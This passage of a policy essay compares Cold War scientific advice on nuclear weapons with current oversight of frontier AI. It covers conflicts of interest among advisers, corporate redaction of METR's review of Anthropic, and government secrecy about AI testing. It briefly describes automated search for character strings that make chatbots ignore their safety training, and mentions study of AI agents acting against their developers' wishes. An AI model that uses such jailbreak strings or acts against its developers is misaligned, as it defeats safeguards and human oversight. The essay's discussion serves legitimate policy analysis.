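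Senior government service does not seem to draw people into a different career either. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* studied 27 former federal chief AI officers and found that the job mostly reinforced the careers they already had. Chief AI officers oversee how their agencies use AI, so the finding bears only indirectly on researchers who test frontier models. But it is consistent with the pattern in the evaluation group, where scientists came for a short time and returned to where they had been.

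Serving the government made Zacharias's summer recruits better off, but under the assumptions used above, a senior company researcher who takes a two-year government post at the federal ceiling gives up about $3.2 million before tax. For the individual, this is the main difference from the Cold War. A few people will accept the loss, particularly those whose earlier shares have already made them rich. An institute that relies on them will get some very good staff, but it will not be able to choose which skills it has or be sure of replacing someone who leaves.

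## Conflicts of interest among advisers

A company researcher could avoid that loss by serving part-time, as the technology executives in the Army do, but the government would then be taking advice from someone who may gain or lose money depending on the advice. Cold War officials faced the same trade-off and handled it less cleanly than admirers of their advisers tend to assume.

### What protected the professors

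The typical adviser of the 1950s was a tenured professor. He owned no shares in the companies that made the weapons he judged, and his university did not make them. After a summer study or a few years on a committee, he would return to his laboratory. Officials who disliked his advice could do little to harm his livelihood. Even Oppenheimer, after he lost his clearance, remained director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton until 1966.

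The universities themselves, however, relied on government money, much of it military. The physicist Richard Garwin taught at the University of Chicago in the early 1950s. In an interview with the historian Finn Aaserud (1986), *Richard Garwin*, he recalled his shock at learning that Chicago's physical sciences division spent about $1 million a year and that only $50,000 of it came from the university. The professors had to raise the rest, and the Navy had helped pay for the cyclotron they worked on. This money gave the whole profession a reason to think well of military research, though it did not push anyone toward a particular verdict on a particular missile.

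Consulting for weapons makers created a more direct conflict. Hans Bethe, a Cornell physicist who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos during the war, sat on PSAC and consulted for many years for AVCO, which developed heat-resistant nose cones for missile warheads. Garwin told Aaserud that he also consulted for AVCO, on Bethe's recommendation, and for General Dynamics, which built the Atlas missile. James Fisk and William Baker of Bell Laboratories joined PSAC in 1957, while their company was developing Nike-Zeus, the Army's proposed defense against ballistic missiles. PSAC advised the president on whether to build it.

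### Did the ties shape the advice?

In *Strange Stability*, the Harvard historian Benjamin Wilson (2025) argues that the scientists and strategists who founded the field of arms control had conflicts of interest. They built the field around strategic stability, a condition in which neither side would strike first because the other could always retaliate. Stability required missiles in hardened silos and on submarines. The public came to see these advisers as a restraint on what Eisenhower called the military-industrial complex, the alliance between the armed forces and the companies that supply them.

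In a 2025 Harvard Gazette interview, *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were*, Wilson said that strategists wanted to protect their retaliatory weapons before they had any theory of stability, and afterward applied the theory inconsistently, often to justify policies they already preferred. The one thing they "always argued for was more research and development". They rejected disarmament as impossible to verify and dangerous, because the first country to rearm would have a large advantage. Wilson pointed out that this conclusion suited the laboratories and contractors they represented.

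Wilson's argument does not require anyone to have lied or taken a bribe, and he thinks some of the advisers served the weapons makers without realizing it. It also weakens the usual evidence for their independence, which is that many of them publicly opposed particular weapons. An adviser could oppose building a missile defense and still recommend paying companies to develop one. Wilson calls this the "doctrine of development without deployment", a phrase that the technology policy scholar J. Nathan Matias (2026) highlights in a blog post also called *Strange Stability*. The companies would then have work whichever side won the public argument, and the adviser would keep both his reputation for independence and his clients.

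Wilson's main example is the dispute over missile defense. In 1967 McNamara announced Sentinel, a limited system to protect American cities against a small Chinese attack, and in 1969 Nixon replaced it with Safeguard, meant mainly to protect American missile silos. Bethe and Garwin criticized such defenses in the March 1968 issue of *Scientific American*, which made them the best-known scientific opponents of the program. Wilson argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2026) that both men continued to work privately for the policy they criticized. According to Matias, the book shows that their first draft supported the kind of system that the published article opposed, and that the magazine's editors persuaded them to change their position.

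Several people who had known the two physicists, including Garwin's son, wrote angry replies. In *Responsibility in scholarship*, the nuclear historian Barton Bernstein (2026) checked the documents and found that Wilson had dropped the "may" from PSAC's 1960 statement that "there may be valid arguments" on one point about Nike-Zeus. Wilson reads a letter Bethe wrote that October as recommending $335 million for missile defense, but Bernstein thinks it is ambiguous and that Bethe may have been endorsing a $63 million cut. Wilson also quoted a 1965 report by a PSAC panel but left out its warning that deployment might be "to the long-term net disadvantage of the United States". On concealment, Bernstein cites a letter attacking Safeguard that Garwin sent to every senator in July 1969, which says in its third paragraph, "I have contributed to the development of the concepts used in Safeguard."

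This seriously weakens the charge that Garwin deceived the public, but it does less to weaken the claim about the pattern of advice. Bernstein suggests that the 1965 panel was divided, and that it gave supporters of missile defense, who wanted to start building, the small concession of more research and design work. That is close to what Wilson means by development without deployment. The two historians largely agree on what the panel recommended but disagree about why. Some of the evidence on motives is in Bethe's papers, which the government has closed to researchers on national security grounds.

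Bernstein also doubts that Garwin consulted for any outside defense contractor after 1952, but Garwin's recollections suggest that he did. He gave Aaserud no dates, but he thought he had been hired at AVCO by Arthur Kantrowitz, who set up the company's research laboratory in 1955. Garwin also said that when he joined IBM in 1952, he arranged to give IBM his outside consulting fees. If that arrangement covered AVCO, he consulted for a weapons maker but made no money from it.

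Other work on the period is consistent with both views. The historian Sarah Bridger, in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*, found that many elite physicists used their influence both to win more government money for research and to strengthen arms control, up to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The weapons laboratories did not want a test ban, so an adviser who pressed for one was opposing a powerful client. But the treaty allowed underground tests, and the laboratories kept testing.

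### An IBM employee in Washington

Garwin spent 41 years at IBM and was among the bluntest advisers any president had. He had designed the device that the United States exploded in its first full hydrogen bomb test, in 1952. He served two terms on PSAC and belonged to JASON from 1966 until he died in 2025. *Remembering Richard Garwin* (Holdren, Jeanloz and von Hippel 2025), a *Physics Today* article by three scientists who had worked with him, reports that IBM let him spend up to a third of his time advising the government. It also reports that IBM insisted he not tell the company what he was working on, so that nobody could blame it for his views.

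Besides giving IBM his fees, he made it a rule to stay out of any question in which the company had a commercial interest, such as which computer an agency should buy. He kept out of JASON in its first years because, as a PSAC adviser, he might have had to review studies he had helped write. Officials were sometimes stricter. He told Aaserud that the Air Force once excluded him from a secret study because it might lead to the purchase of about $25 million of computers. He thought this ridiculous, since IBM was then roughly a thousand times that size, but he did not mind missing the study.

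Garwin's candor caused more trouble for his government clients than for IBM. The Air Force wanted the C-5 transport plane to move Army divisions to Europe, but a panel he chaired found that ships could do the job at a seventh of the cost. Another of his panels reviewed the supersonic airliner that Nixon wanted and, according to Holdren and colleagues, concluded that it would lose money and that its noise would be a public nuisance. The administration refused to release the report. Garwin declined invitations to testify for more than a year, then went to Congress after officials gave testimony he considered deceptive, and he used only public information. He compared himself to a lawyer with several clients, who may serve one as long as he does not use what he learned from another. The physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel (1974), in *Advice and Dissent*, describe the same problem with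 missile defense, where officials publicly misrepresented what their confidential advisers had told them about Sentinel and Safeguard. An adviser whose employer would have punished him for speaking out could not have corrected the officials.

Most of this account comes from Garwin and his friends, but the public dissent is on the record. Garwin's arrangement of working for IBM while advising the government worked largely because IBM did not make the weapons he usually judged. The closest it came to a conflict was in 1953, when MIT's Jerrold Zacharias asked to borrow him for a study of extending air defense over the oceans. IBM, which was then developing the computers for the country's air defense network, urged him to go. Garwin told the leaders of the study that he did not see the point, because by the time anyone could build the extension, the threat would come from missiles. A Google engineer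 who advised on submarines today would be in much the same position, but one who advised on frontier AI would be judging his employer's main line of business, with his own shares at stake.

### The company that could not build missiles

The Air Force could not count on having an adviser like Garwin for every program, and it had already moved one group of advisers, RAND, out of a company. RAND began after the war as a project inside the Douglas Aircraft Company. Its potential influence on the Air Force raised fears of a conflict of interest, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *High Tech Trailblazers*. In 1948 the Air Force, with Douglas's agreement, transferred the project and its staff to a new nonprofit corporation.

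The same problem arose again on a larger scale with ballistic missiles. When the program began in earnest in 1954, nobody "in uniform or out" had a management team able to run it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF's Missile Program* (1964). Aircraft companies knew how to build airframes, but a missile also needed guidance, engines and a warhead that could survive re-entry, and all of these had to work together. The Air Force therefore hired Ramo-Wooldridge as its technical adviser. Simon Ramo and Dean Wooldridge had founded the firm the year before, after leaving Hughes Aircraft, with money from Thompson Products, a maker of car and aircraft parts. The firm had already done the staff work for the committee of scientists that urged the Air Force to speed up missile development.

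The Air Force gave separate contracts to the companies that built the missile's airframe, engines and other main parts. Ramo-Wooldridge drew up specifications, checked the builders' work and told them what to change. Because Ramo-Wooldridge would be directing these companies and seeing their designs, the Air Force barred it from making parts for the missile without special permission.

The builders were still unhappy. Convair, which had been developing the Atlas missile and expected to manage it, had to take technical direction from a firm with no factory. Other builders feared that Ramo-Wooldridge would use what it learned about their designs and costs to compete with them later. This fear became more plausible in 1958, when Ramo-Wooldridge merged with Thompson Products and its missile advisers, now in a subsidiary called Space Technology Laboratories, became part of a manufacturer. The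 subsidiary had also started to build spacecraft, which the ban on missile parts did not cover.

In response to the complaints, the House Committee on Government Operations recommended in 1959 that the subsidiary, Space Technology Laboratories, become a nonprofit institute like RAND. The Air Force instead founded a new nonprofit, the Aerospace Corporation, in June 1960, and many of the subsidiary's engineers moved there. Space Technology Laboratories kept some of its existing missile work and became free to compete for other hardware. In effect, the Air Force had made the company's owners choose between giving advice and selling equipment. Federal procurement regulations later barred companies that gave technical direction on a weapon system from also supplying the system or its major parts.

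Robert Jensen, Aerospace's general counsel, explained in *The Nonprofit Aerospace Corporation as Third Party Systems Architect-Engineer* (1964) how the Air Force benefited from the corporation's nonprofit status. Aerospace could not pay dividends or unreasonable salaries, and it would risk its tax exemption if it went into business, so it posed "no threat to industry". This mattered because its engineers needed the builders' trade secrets. Companies hid these from rivals and sometimes from the government, which might use them to invite competing bids. Aerospace promised to guard them as carefully as its own, but warned that it would have to give them to the government on request. Employees in sensitive posts had to report their outside interests to management regularly. Jensen reported that industry and the government had received these rules well, though as general counsel he had an interest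 in saying so. His point about secrets still holds, because a company has little reason to share them with an adviser that may later bid against it.

The rule covered only conflicts between advising and selling. Aerospace had a strong reason not to displease the Air Force, which gave it most of its work. PSAC could contradict the military services because it answered to the president.

### The president's council in 2026

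On March 25, 2026, the White House named the first 13 members of the new PCAST, the present-day counterpart of PSAC. The council now also has a report on AI risk to write. Only one of the 13, the quantum physicist John Martinis of the University of California, Santa Barbara, works at a university. *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Jacob Taylor, American Institute of Physics, 2026) compares the list with earlier councils. Of the 15 people who served in Trump's first term, eight were university scientists, five were chief technology officers or heads of research, and two were chief executives. The councils of Clinton, Bush, Obama and Biden had a similar balance. Nearly all the 2026 members are current or former chief executives of technology companies.

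*Trump's new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires—and just one scientist*, a *Nature* report republished in *Scientific American*, gives slightly different numbers for the first Trump council because it leaves out the chairs.

| Council | Members, without chairs | Academic scientists | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump, first term | 13 | 7 | 54% |
| Biden | 28 | 19 | 68% |
| Trump, March 2026 | 13 | 1 | 8% |

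Trump's order allows up to 24 members, and the White House said it would soon name more. On April 9 the roster had not changed, and Martinis was still the only academic, according to Jennifer Zeitzer's *White House Announces New Members of President's Council on Science and Technology* (2026). Even if professors had filled all 11 remaining seats, academics would have held 12 of 24, a smaller share than under Biden.

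Eight of the 13 had a direct stake in AI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and the Google co-founder Sergey Brin have large holdings in companies that train advanced models, and Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm invests in AI companies. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of AMD and Michael Dell run companies that sell the chips and servers. Larry Ellison and Safra Catz come from Oracle, which rents out computing power. The rule that the Air Force adopted in 1960 for contractors who directed a particular program would have kept all these companies from serving as its technical adviser on AI systems. Nobody applied that rule to presidential committees, as the presence of Fisk and Baker on PSAC shows, but most PSAC members were professors who had no stake in Nike-Zeus and could argue with them.

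### Professors with company money

Appointing more professors would help only if they were independent. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla found that, among computer science faculty at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto whose funding they could trace, more than half had received money from large technology companies. These four universities are unusually close to the industry, so the share across the field is probably lower. But the figure dates from before ChatGPT, and companies have since put far more money into AI.

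Some professors have also held jobs at companies that develop AI. Geoffrey Hinton worked at Google for ten years while he kept his position at the University of Toronto, and Yann LeCun led AI research at Facebook while he was a professor at New York University. Researchers who take no money from a company may still need its permission to study its newest models, or its computing credits to run experiments. The company can withdraw either, much as the Air Force could cut off Oppenheimer's access.

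A professor's dependence on a frontier AI company resembles the Chicago physicists' dependence on the Navy. But the Navy bought weapons and wanted to know whether they would work, while a frontier company sells the product the professor would be judging and gains if officials think it safe. Company money therefore puts more pressure on an adviser's verdict than most military grants did, though perhaps less than AVCO's fees. Wilson told the Harvard Gazette he had a hunch that Silicon Valley now supplies some of the most influential advocates of weapons research. Matias thinks some AI scientists keep quiet about their investments and consulting work, but gives no numbers.

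Matias acknowledges that critics of the industry have interests too. He writes that when he and other independent researchers call for independent evaluation of AI, they are also making a financial argument, because someone would have to pay for it. He would like governments, universities, nonprofits and auditing firms to offer stable middle-class jobs to people who test AI, as they do for people who test medicines and cars. He also cites a naval officer's observation that physicists had unusual influence over nuclear policy because nobody used the weapons, which left officials dependent on experts' forecasts. People use AI every day, so outsiders can check many claims about it against evidence. They cannot yet check forecasts of what future models will do, and an adviser's interests matter most for those forecasts.

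### Executives as advisers

Supporters of the new council can say that chief executives know things no professor can look up. Huang, for example, knows which chips will exist in three years and who has ordered them. Some members also have technical training, including Su and two heads of nuclear energy companies, who hold doctorates from MIT. Laura Greene, a physicist who served on Biden's council, told *Nature* that Su and Martinis were outstanding. Executives can also commit their companies, which a committee of professors cannot do. In July 2023, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would let outside experts test their models before release. And everyone knows what Huang sells, so officials can discount his advice accordingly, which is harder with a professor whose consulting contracts are private.

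The companies' 2023 promises are weak support for appointing executives, however, because the White House got the promises by bargaining and did not need to make anyone an adviser. Knowledge is a better reason to appoint someone, but it favors the engineers and heads of research whom earlier presidents chose. The council also has gaps in its knowledge. Vaughan Cooper, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Pittsburgh, complained that the council had no biologist, and one of the main fears about frontier AI is that it could help someone make a biological weapon.

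The council's members also share some commercial interests. Meta and Google compete, as the Air Force and the Navy did, and each might expose the other's exaggerations. But chip makers, cloud companies and model developers all gain if the government helps them build data centers quickly and regulates them lightly, so no member has a commercial reason to disagree on those questions. According to Scientific American, staff from a federally funded research center write most of the council's reports, which reduces the members' control over the text, but members can still influence which subjects the staff take up.

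The government used to make executives sell their shares before drawing on their knowledge. When Eisenhower chose Charles Wilson, the president of General Motors, as secretary of defense in 1953, the Senate would not confirm him until he agreed to sell about $2.5 million of the company's stock. Zuckerberg and Ellison would be very unlikely to sell their shares for a part-time seat on a council. The council could instead question them without appointing them, as congressional committees do.

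## State secrets and company secrets

A committee that questions an AI company's chief executive learns what the executive chooses to tell it. PSAC had better access to information about nuclear weapons because the president could order the people who held the secrets to share them.

### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 defined Restricted Data as all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing the nuclear materials in them, and generating power from those materials, except what the Atomic Energy Commission judged safe to publish. Most government secrets become secret when an official marks a document, but Restricted Data needed no mark, so the law covered a private citizen's notebook as well as a Los Alamos blueprint. In 1979 the government used the law against *The Progressive*, a small magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland,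 who wrote the article, had no clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked the article for six months, until a newspaper printed much the same information and the government dropped the case.

To get a clearance, a scientist filled in a long questionnaire about his relatives, his past addresses and the organizations he had joined. FBI agents interviewed people who knew him and reported on what the Act called his "character, associations, and loyalty". The Commission then decided whether giving him access would endanger the country. If he passed, he received a Q clearance. The armed services ran their own clearances for military secrets, so an adviser who worked with both atomic and military secrets needed two clearances.

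A clearance only made an adviser eligible to see secret documents. The official who held a particular document also had to agree that he needed it for his work, a rule known as "need to know". The rule descended from the Manhattan Project. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay on the history of governing new technologies, recounts how General Leslie Groves limited what any one person there knew about the whole project. The rule let officials quietly keep a document from an adviser without questioning his loyalty, and he could not easily ask for a document he didn't know existed. It may also explain why Dyson and his coauthors read the Army's war games but apparently not the Pacific Command's war plans.

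All these barriers lay within one government, however, and the president could override them. In November 1960 Eisenhower sent Kistiakowsky, his science adviser, to the Strategic Air Command's headquarters in Omaha to examine the first combined American plan for nuclear war. The generals who wrote the plan had not wanted his opinion, but they could not refuse a visitor sent by the president. George Rathjens, one of two colleagues Kistiakowsky took along, looked up a Soviet city about the size of Hiroshima. According to Fred Kaplan's history *The Wizards of Armageddon*, the plan assigned it one bomb of 4.5 megatons and three more of 1.1 megatons, together about 500 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Kistiakowsky told Eisenhower that the plan called for far more destruction than necessary.

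A single system cleared everyone, so scientists who disagreed could also check each other's work. In 1959 Albert Latter, a RAND physicist who opposed a ban on nuclear tests, calculated that a bomb set off inside a large underground cavern might shake the earth about 300 times less than an ordinary underground test. If he was right, the Soviet Union could cheat on a ban without much risk of detection. Bethe, perhaps the ban's best-known scientific supporter, checked the theory and agreed with it. That November he presented it to Soviet scientists in Geneva, even though it weakened his case for a ban. Latter worked for an Air Force contractor and Bethe for a university, but neither employer owned the physics or could stop the other side from examining it.

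The system seriously harmed people outside it. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* describes how the FBI and a congressional committee smeared members of the scientists' federation that had lobbied for civilian control of nuclear energy, and how officials often denied their lawyers the information they needed to reply. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission made *Scientific American* burn 3,000 copies of an issue because of an article by Bethe on the hydrogen bomb, although the technical facts in it were already public. The government decided which critics got clearance, and secrecy helped those critics while silencing the rest.

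### Secrets that belong to companies

No law makes information about frontier AI secret from the moment it is created. American law protects a trade secret if it is valuable because others do not know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it confidential. The owner may share it with anyone, but a company that shows its training methods to an outsider without a confidentiality agreement may lose that protection. Even a company that wants advice therefore has a reason to limit what advisers see and repeat.

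Each frontier company therefore decides for itself whether to grant access, and it can decide differently each time. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). Officials can give a professor security clearance to read every war plan the Pentagon has, but that does not entitle him to see how OpenAI trained a model. If a company gives its secrets to an agency, a criminal statute punishes federal employees who disclose them without authority, and companies may insist that any adviser the agency brings in promise similar secrecy.

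Staff contracts also limit what employees can tell outsiders. Engineers at frontier companies sign confidentiality agreements, as weapons scientists signed secrecy pledges, but the weapons scientists could talk to cleared colleagues at other institutions. Until May 2024, OpenAI also asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It withdrew the demand after press reports, but former employees still had to protect its secrets. Federal law lets an employee reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official to report a suspected crime or other violation. That protection is narrow because it doesn't cover an employee who finds a model alarming but has no violation to report.

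Latter and Bethe have few equivalents among today's companies. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for dangerous behavior and published the results, and each relaxed some safeguards to make the tests more useful. Each company was checked by a competent rival, but only on models already on sale, through the interface that customers use. Neither opened its training data or its unreleased research. Los Alamos and Livermore also competed, to design each new warhead, but they worked for the same agency, which could ask one laboratory what was wrong with the other's design. No agency can get Google and OpenAI to review each other's designs merely by asking.

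### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

The best recent test of company secrecy is an outside review of Anthropic, which agreed with the findings. Staff from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier AI models, worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they put in the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyze the data.

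Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before publication. The report opens with a statement on how the company used that right. METR could state its main conclusions freely, including its estimate that the models were improving about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had secured the right to disclose that cuts had been made and whether its findings depended on the removed material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It warned that some cuts were hard even to describe without revealing what they protected.

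Readers can still check a fair amount. They know who did the work, for how long, and with what kinds of data. They also know that the central estimate comes from Anthropic's version of a public index of test scores, and they could attempt a rough version of the calculation with published scores for released models. METR also reported that its estimate falls when it includes other developers' models. It said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models are.

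The reasons for the speed-up are much harder to check. METR guessed that AI caused most of it but called that judgment substantially uncertain. Test scores cannot settle the question because they would look the same if the company had simply hired more people or bought more chips. METR also wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes its removal matter more. An honest summary loses little when the evidence points clearly one way, but a second reader might reach a different conclusion from ambiguous evidence. Bethe could go through Latter's calculation himself, whereas a professor who doubts METR's reading of the Anthropic data can only decide how much to trust METR.

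An earlier review had left out much less. In the spring of 2026, METR studied the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, none of the four companies had removed anything important to its conclusions. The later review dealt with how a company speeds up the improvement of its models, which is worth far more to competitors. If this pattern holds, companies will be most secretive about the questions on future progress that officials most need help with.

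Even a heavily edited inside review can correct what a company tells the public. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models and gave METR a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company put its central estimate just under two, thought this more likely too high than too low, and conceded that the true figure might exceed two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

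The company has a defensible reason for the cuts. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive, so the company shows it to evaluators who then publish their reasoning. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called on the industry to slow down. If rapid progress is dangerous, publishing the techniques behind it could increase the danger.

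This argument does not explain why the company would refuse a confidential request from a legislature. On November 27 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the unedited report. Pip White, the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4. White (2026) wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the cuts make it "hard for others to verify METR's work", which she called a trade-off the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material but did not justify withholding it from a committee in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. Congress did not have to make such requests about the bomb, because the 1946 Act required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep a joint committee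 of both houses "fully and currently informed".

The government took 35 years to release the Vietnam study by Dyson and his colleagues, whereas METR published within a week of finishing its work at Anthropic. But the Pentagon officials who cleared the Vietnam study had to apply public rules, and a requester who objected to their cuts could appeal and then go to court. Since 1995 the government has also had to review most classified records of historical value after 25 years, although Restricted Data is exempt. Nobody outside Anthropic can appeal against its cuts, and the cuts have no expiry date. Anthropic was also editing an assessment of itself, much as the Air Force once controlled Project Vista's criticism of its plans, although Anthropic, unlike the Air Force, let the conclusions out.

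Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, thinks trusted reviewers are a poor substitute for open evidence at this stage. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she points out that there are no settled methods for studying loss of control of AI, and that companies rarely make claims precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute. Scientists usually settle on methods by attacking each other's data, which they cannot do when a few people hold the data in confidence. Accountants can audit a company's books confidentially because their profession long ago agreed in public on how to keep books.

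### The government's own secrets about testing

The US government has also added secrets. In June 2026 the president ordered officials to create a nominally voluntary framework for giving the government early access to the most advanced models. The White House finished it by the August 1 deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

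On August 7 the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records, and it later sued. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the nonprofit's case. In September Protect Democracy reached an agreement with the government and narrowed its request to a few kinds of document, but the administration then declined to produce them, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of October 30, the government listed 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld all of them in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) goes through the list.

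| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework itself, dated July 31 | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; internal deliberation and legal advice |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24 | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming "trusted partners" | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

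The trusted partners are organizations that may use a model before its release. The government said it took their names from confidential customer lists that the companies submitted. It therefore withheld the same messages as both state secrets and company secrets, so an outsider who overcame one objection would still face the other. Protect Democracy also asked for the terms on which companies join a related clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, but the government listed no such record.

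Some of this secrecy probably makes sense. A list of organizations with early access to a powerful model would help someone trying to steal it, and companies might stop sharing customer lists that could become public. It is harder to see why all seven pages of the framework need the same protection. Scientists who can't read it can't criticize it or tell whether officials are testing for the right dangers, or testing at all. During the Cold War the public at least knew who sat on PSAC.

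An official adviser, though, could get the framework more easily than the evidence missing from METR's assessment. The government owns the framework, so the White House could clear a committee and give it the seven pages the same day, as Eisenhower did with the war plan. The White House would still need Anthropic's agreement, or a legal power to compel the company, to show the committee what METR saw.

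### What anyone can examine

Outsiders can nonetheless learn far more about AI than they could about nuclear weapons. Companies publish some of their methods, and a rival may discover and publish what one company keeps secret. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in 2017. OpenAI kept its method secret when it introduced a model trained to reason at length in September 2024. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model that anyone could download, with a paper describing its training, and university groups soon reproduced parts of the work.

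Downloadable models also help people study closed ones. In 2023 Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and others, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, used open models to search automatically for strings of characters that would make a chatbot ignore its safety training. The same strings worked on commercial chatbots whose inner workings the researchers had never seen, although far better on some than on others. The researchers needed no clearance or company permission. Physicists outside the weapons program could not do comparable work because they had no way to get a warhead to test.

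These tests show what a released model does when someone uses it. They reveal less about unreleased models or versions without safeguards, and a company can change a product overnight. They cannot show how quickly AI is speeding up research inside a company, which is why METR had to go inside.

Replacing AI trade secrets with a version of Restricted Data would put all the secrets under one owner who could open them to advisers, but the nuclear record gives several reasons for caution. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* concludes that postwar secrecy cut off legitimate research, hindered private investment and stifled political debate, while failing to stop the Soviet Union from building its own bombs. Secrecy can also reveal information. When Soviet physicists noticed in the early 1940s that papers on fission were disappearing from American journals, they took it as a sign that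 the weapon was possible. Vermeer (2024), in the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, adds that information is much harder to govern than physical things, so controls on information are often necessary but seldom enough. The law on Restricted Data worked alongside control of uranium and plutonium. An AI version would also have to cover work already under way in thousands of companies and universities, many of them abroad, and would probably silence the outsiders who find flaws in released models.

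### Five experts and a secret cipher

A less drastic option is to let a few outside experts see a secret and report to everyone else. The US government tried this in 1993, in a field that, like AI, had many private experts. President Bill Clinton had announced a plan to put a new encryption chip, soon known as Clipper, into telephones. The chip used Skipjack, a cipher that the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed and classified, to scramble conversations. Two government-approved agents would each hold half of every chip's key, so that officials with legal authority could combine the halves and listen in. Cryptographers outside the government were used to public ciphers such as the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which they had been attacking in print for more than fifteen years. Many suspected that the NSA had built a hidden weakness into Skipjack.

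To reassure them, the government invited eleven experts to examine the secret design. They had to get security clearances and agree to report publicly without revealing how the cipher worked. Six declined. The five who accepted were Ernest Brickell of Sandia, Dorothy Denning of Georgetown University, Stephen Kent of the research company BBN, David Maher of AT&T, and Walter Tuchman, who had led the IBM team that developed DES.

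They first met for three days in June at a research center of the Institute for Defense Analyses, the nonprofit that Killian had helped found. The designer of Skipjack described the whole cipher and the reason for each feature, and the head of the NSA's evaluation team explained how his staff had tried to break it. Over the next month, Denning ran tests on an NSA supercomputer with the agency's help, while Kent compared Skipjack with other secret NSA ciphers he already knew. After a second three-day meeting, they published three conclusions on July 28 in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993).

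They saw no significant risk that anyone would break Skipjack in the next 30 to 40 years by trying every key. The argument was simple enough for readers to check. A Skipjack key has 80 bits and a DES key has 56, so there are 2^24 times as many Skipjack keys. If the cost of computing halves every 18 months, it will take 24 × 1.5 = 36 years for an attack on Skipjack to cost what an attack on DES cost in 1993.

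The panel also saw no significant risk of a shortcut, an attack that exploits a flaw in the design. Readers had to trust the panel on this. It admitted that it did not have time for a full evaluation, which would take many person-years, so it "concentrated on reviewing NSA's design and evaluation process" and added some tests of its own. It also concluded that Skipjack's strength did not depend on keeping the design secret. The government needed secrecy for other reasons. One was that anyone who knew the design could build compatible devices without the access for law enforcement.

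Many cryptographers were not persuaded. The panel had spent only a few weeks on the cipher and relied heavily on the agency whose honesty was in doubt. Its members were respected, but not all were independent. Denning publicly supported the Clipper plan, Maher was working on the AT&T telephone that would contain the chip, and Brickell's employer ran a government laboratory. Cryptographers trusted a cipher only after many rivals had tried and failed to break it, and five people who could not publish the details could not replace that process. Critics of Clipper objected above all to the government keeping copies of the keys, and a strong cipher did not address that objection.

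The first serious flaw turned up elsewhere in the system. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found it without needing the secret design, by experimenting with a prototype card that used Skipjack. Each device sent a block of data that let officials recover the key, and the receiving device checked the block with a code only 16 bits long. A user could try random blocks until one passed, then encrypt with Skipjack while officials recovered nothing useful. This took about 65,000 attempts on average, or roughly 40 minutes on Blaze's card. NSA staff had briefed the panel on this block of data, but the panel had put off its judgment of the wider system to a final report, which seems never to have appeared.

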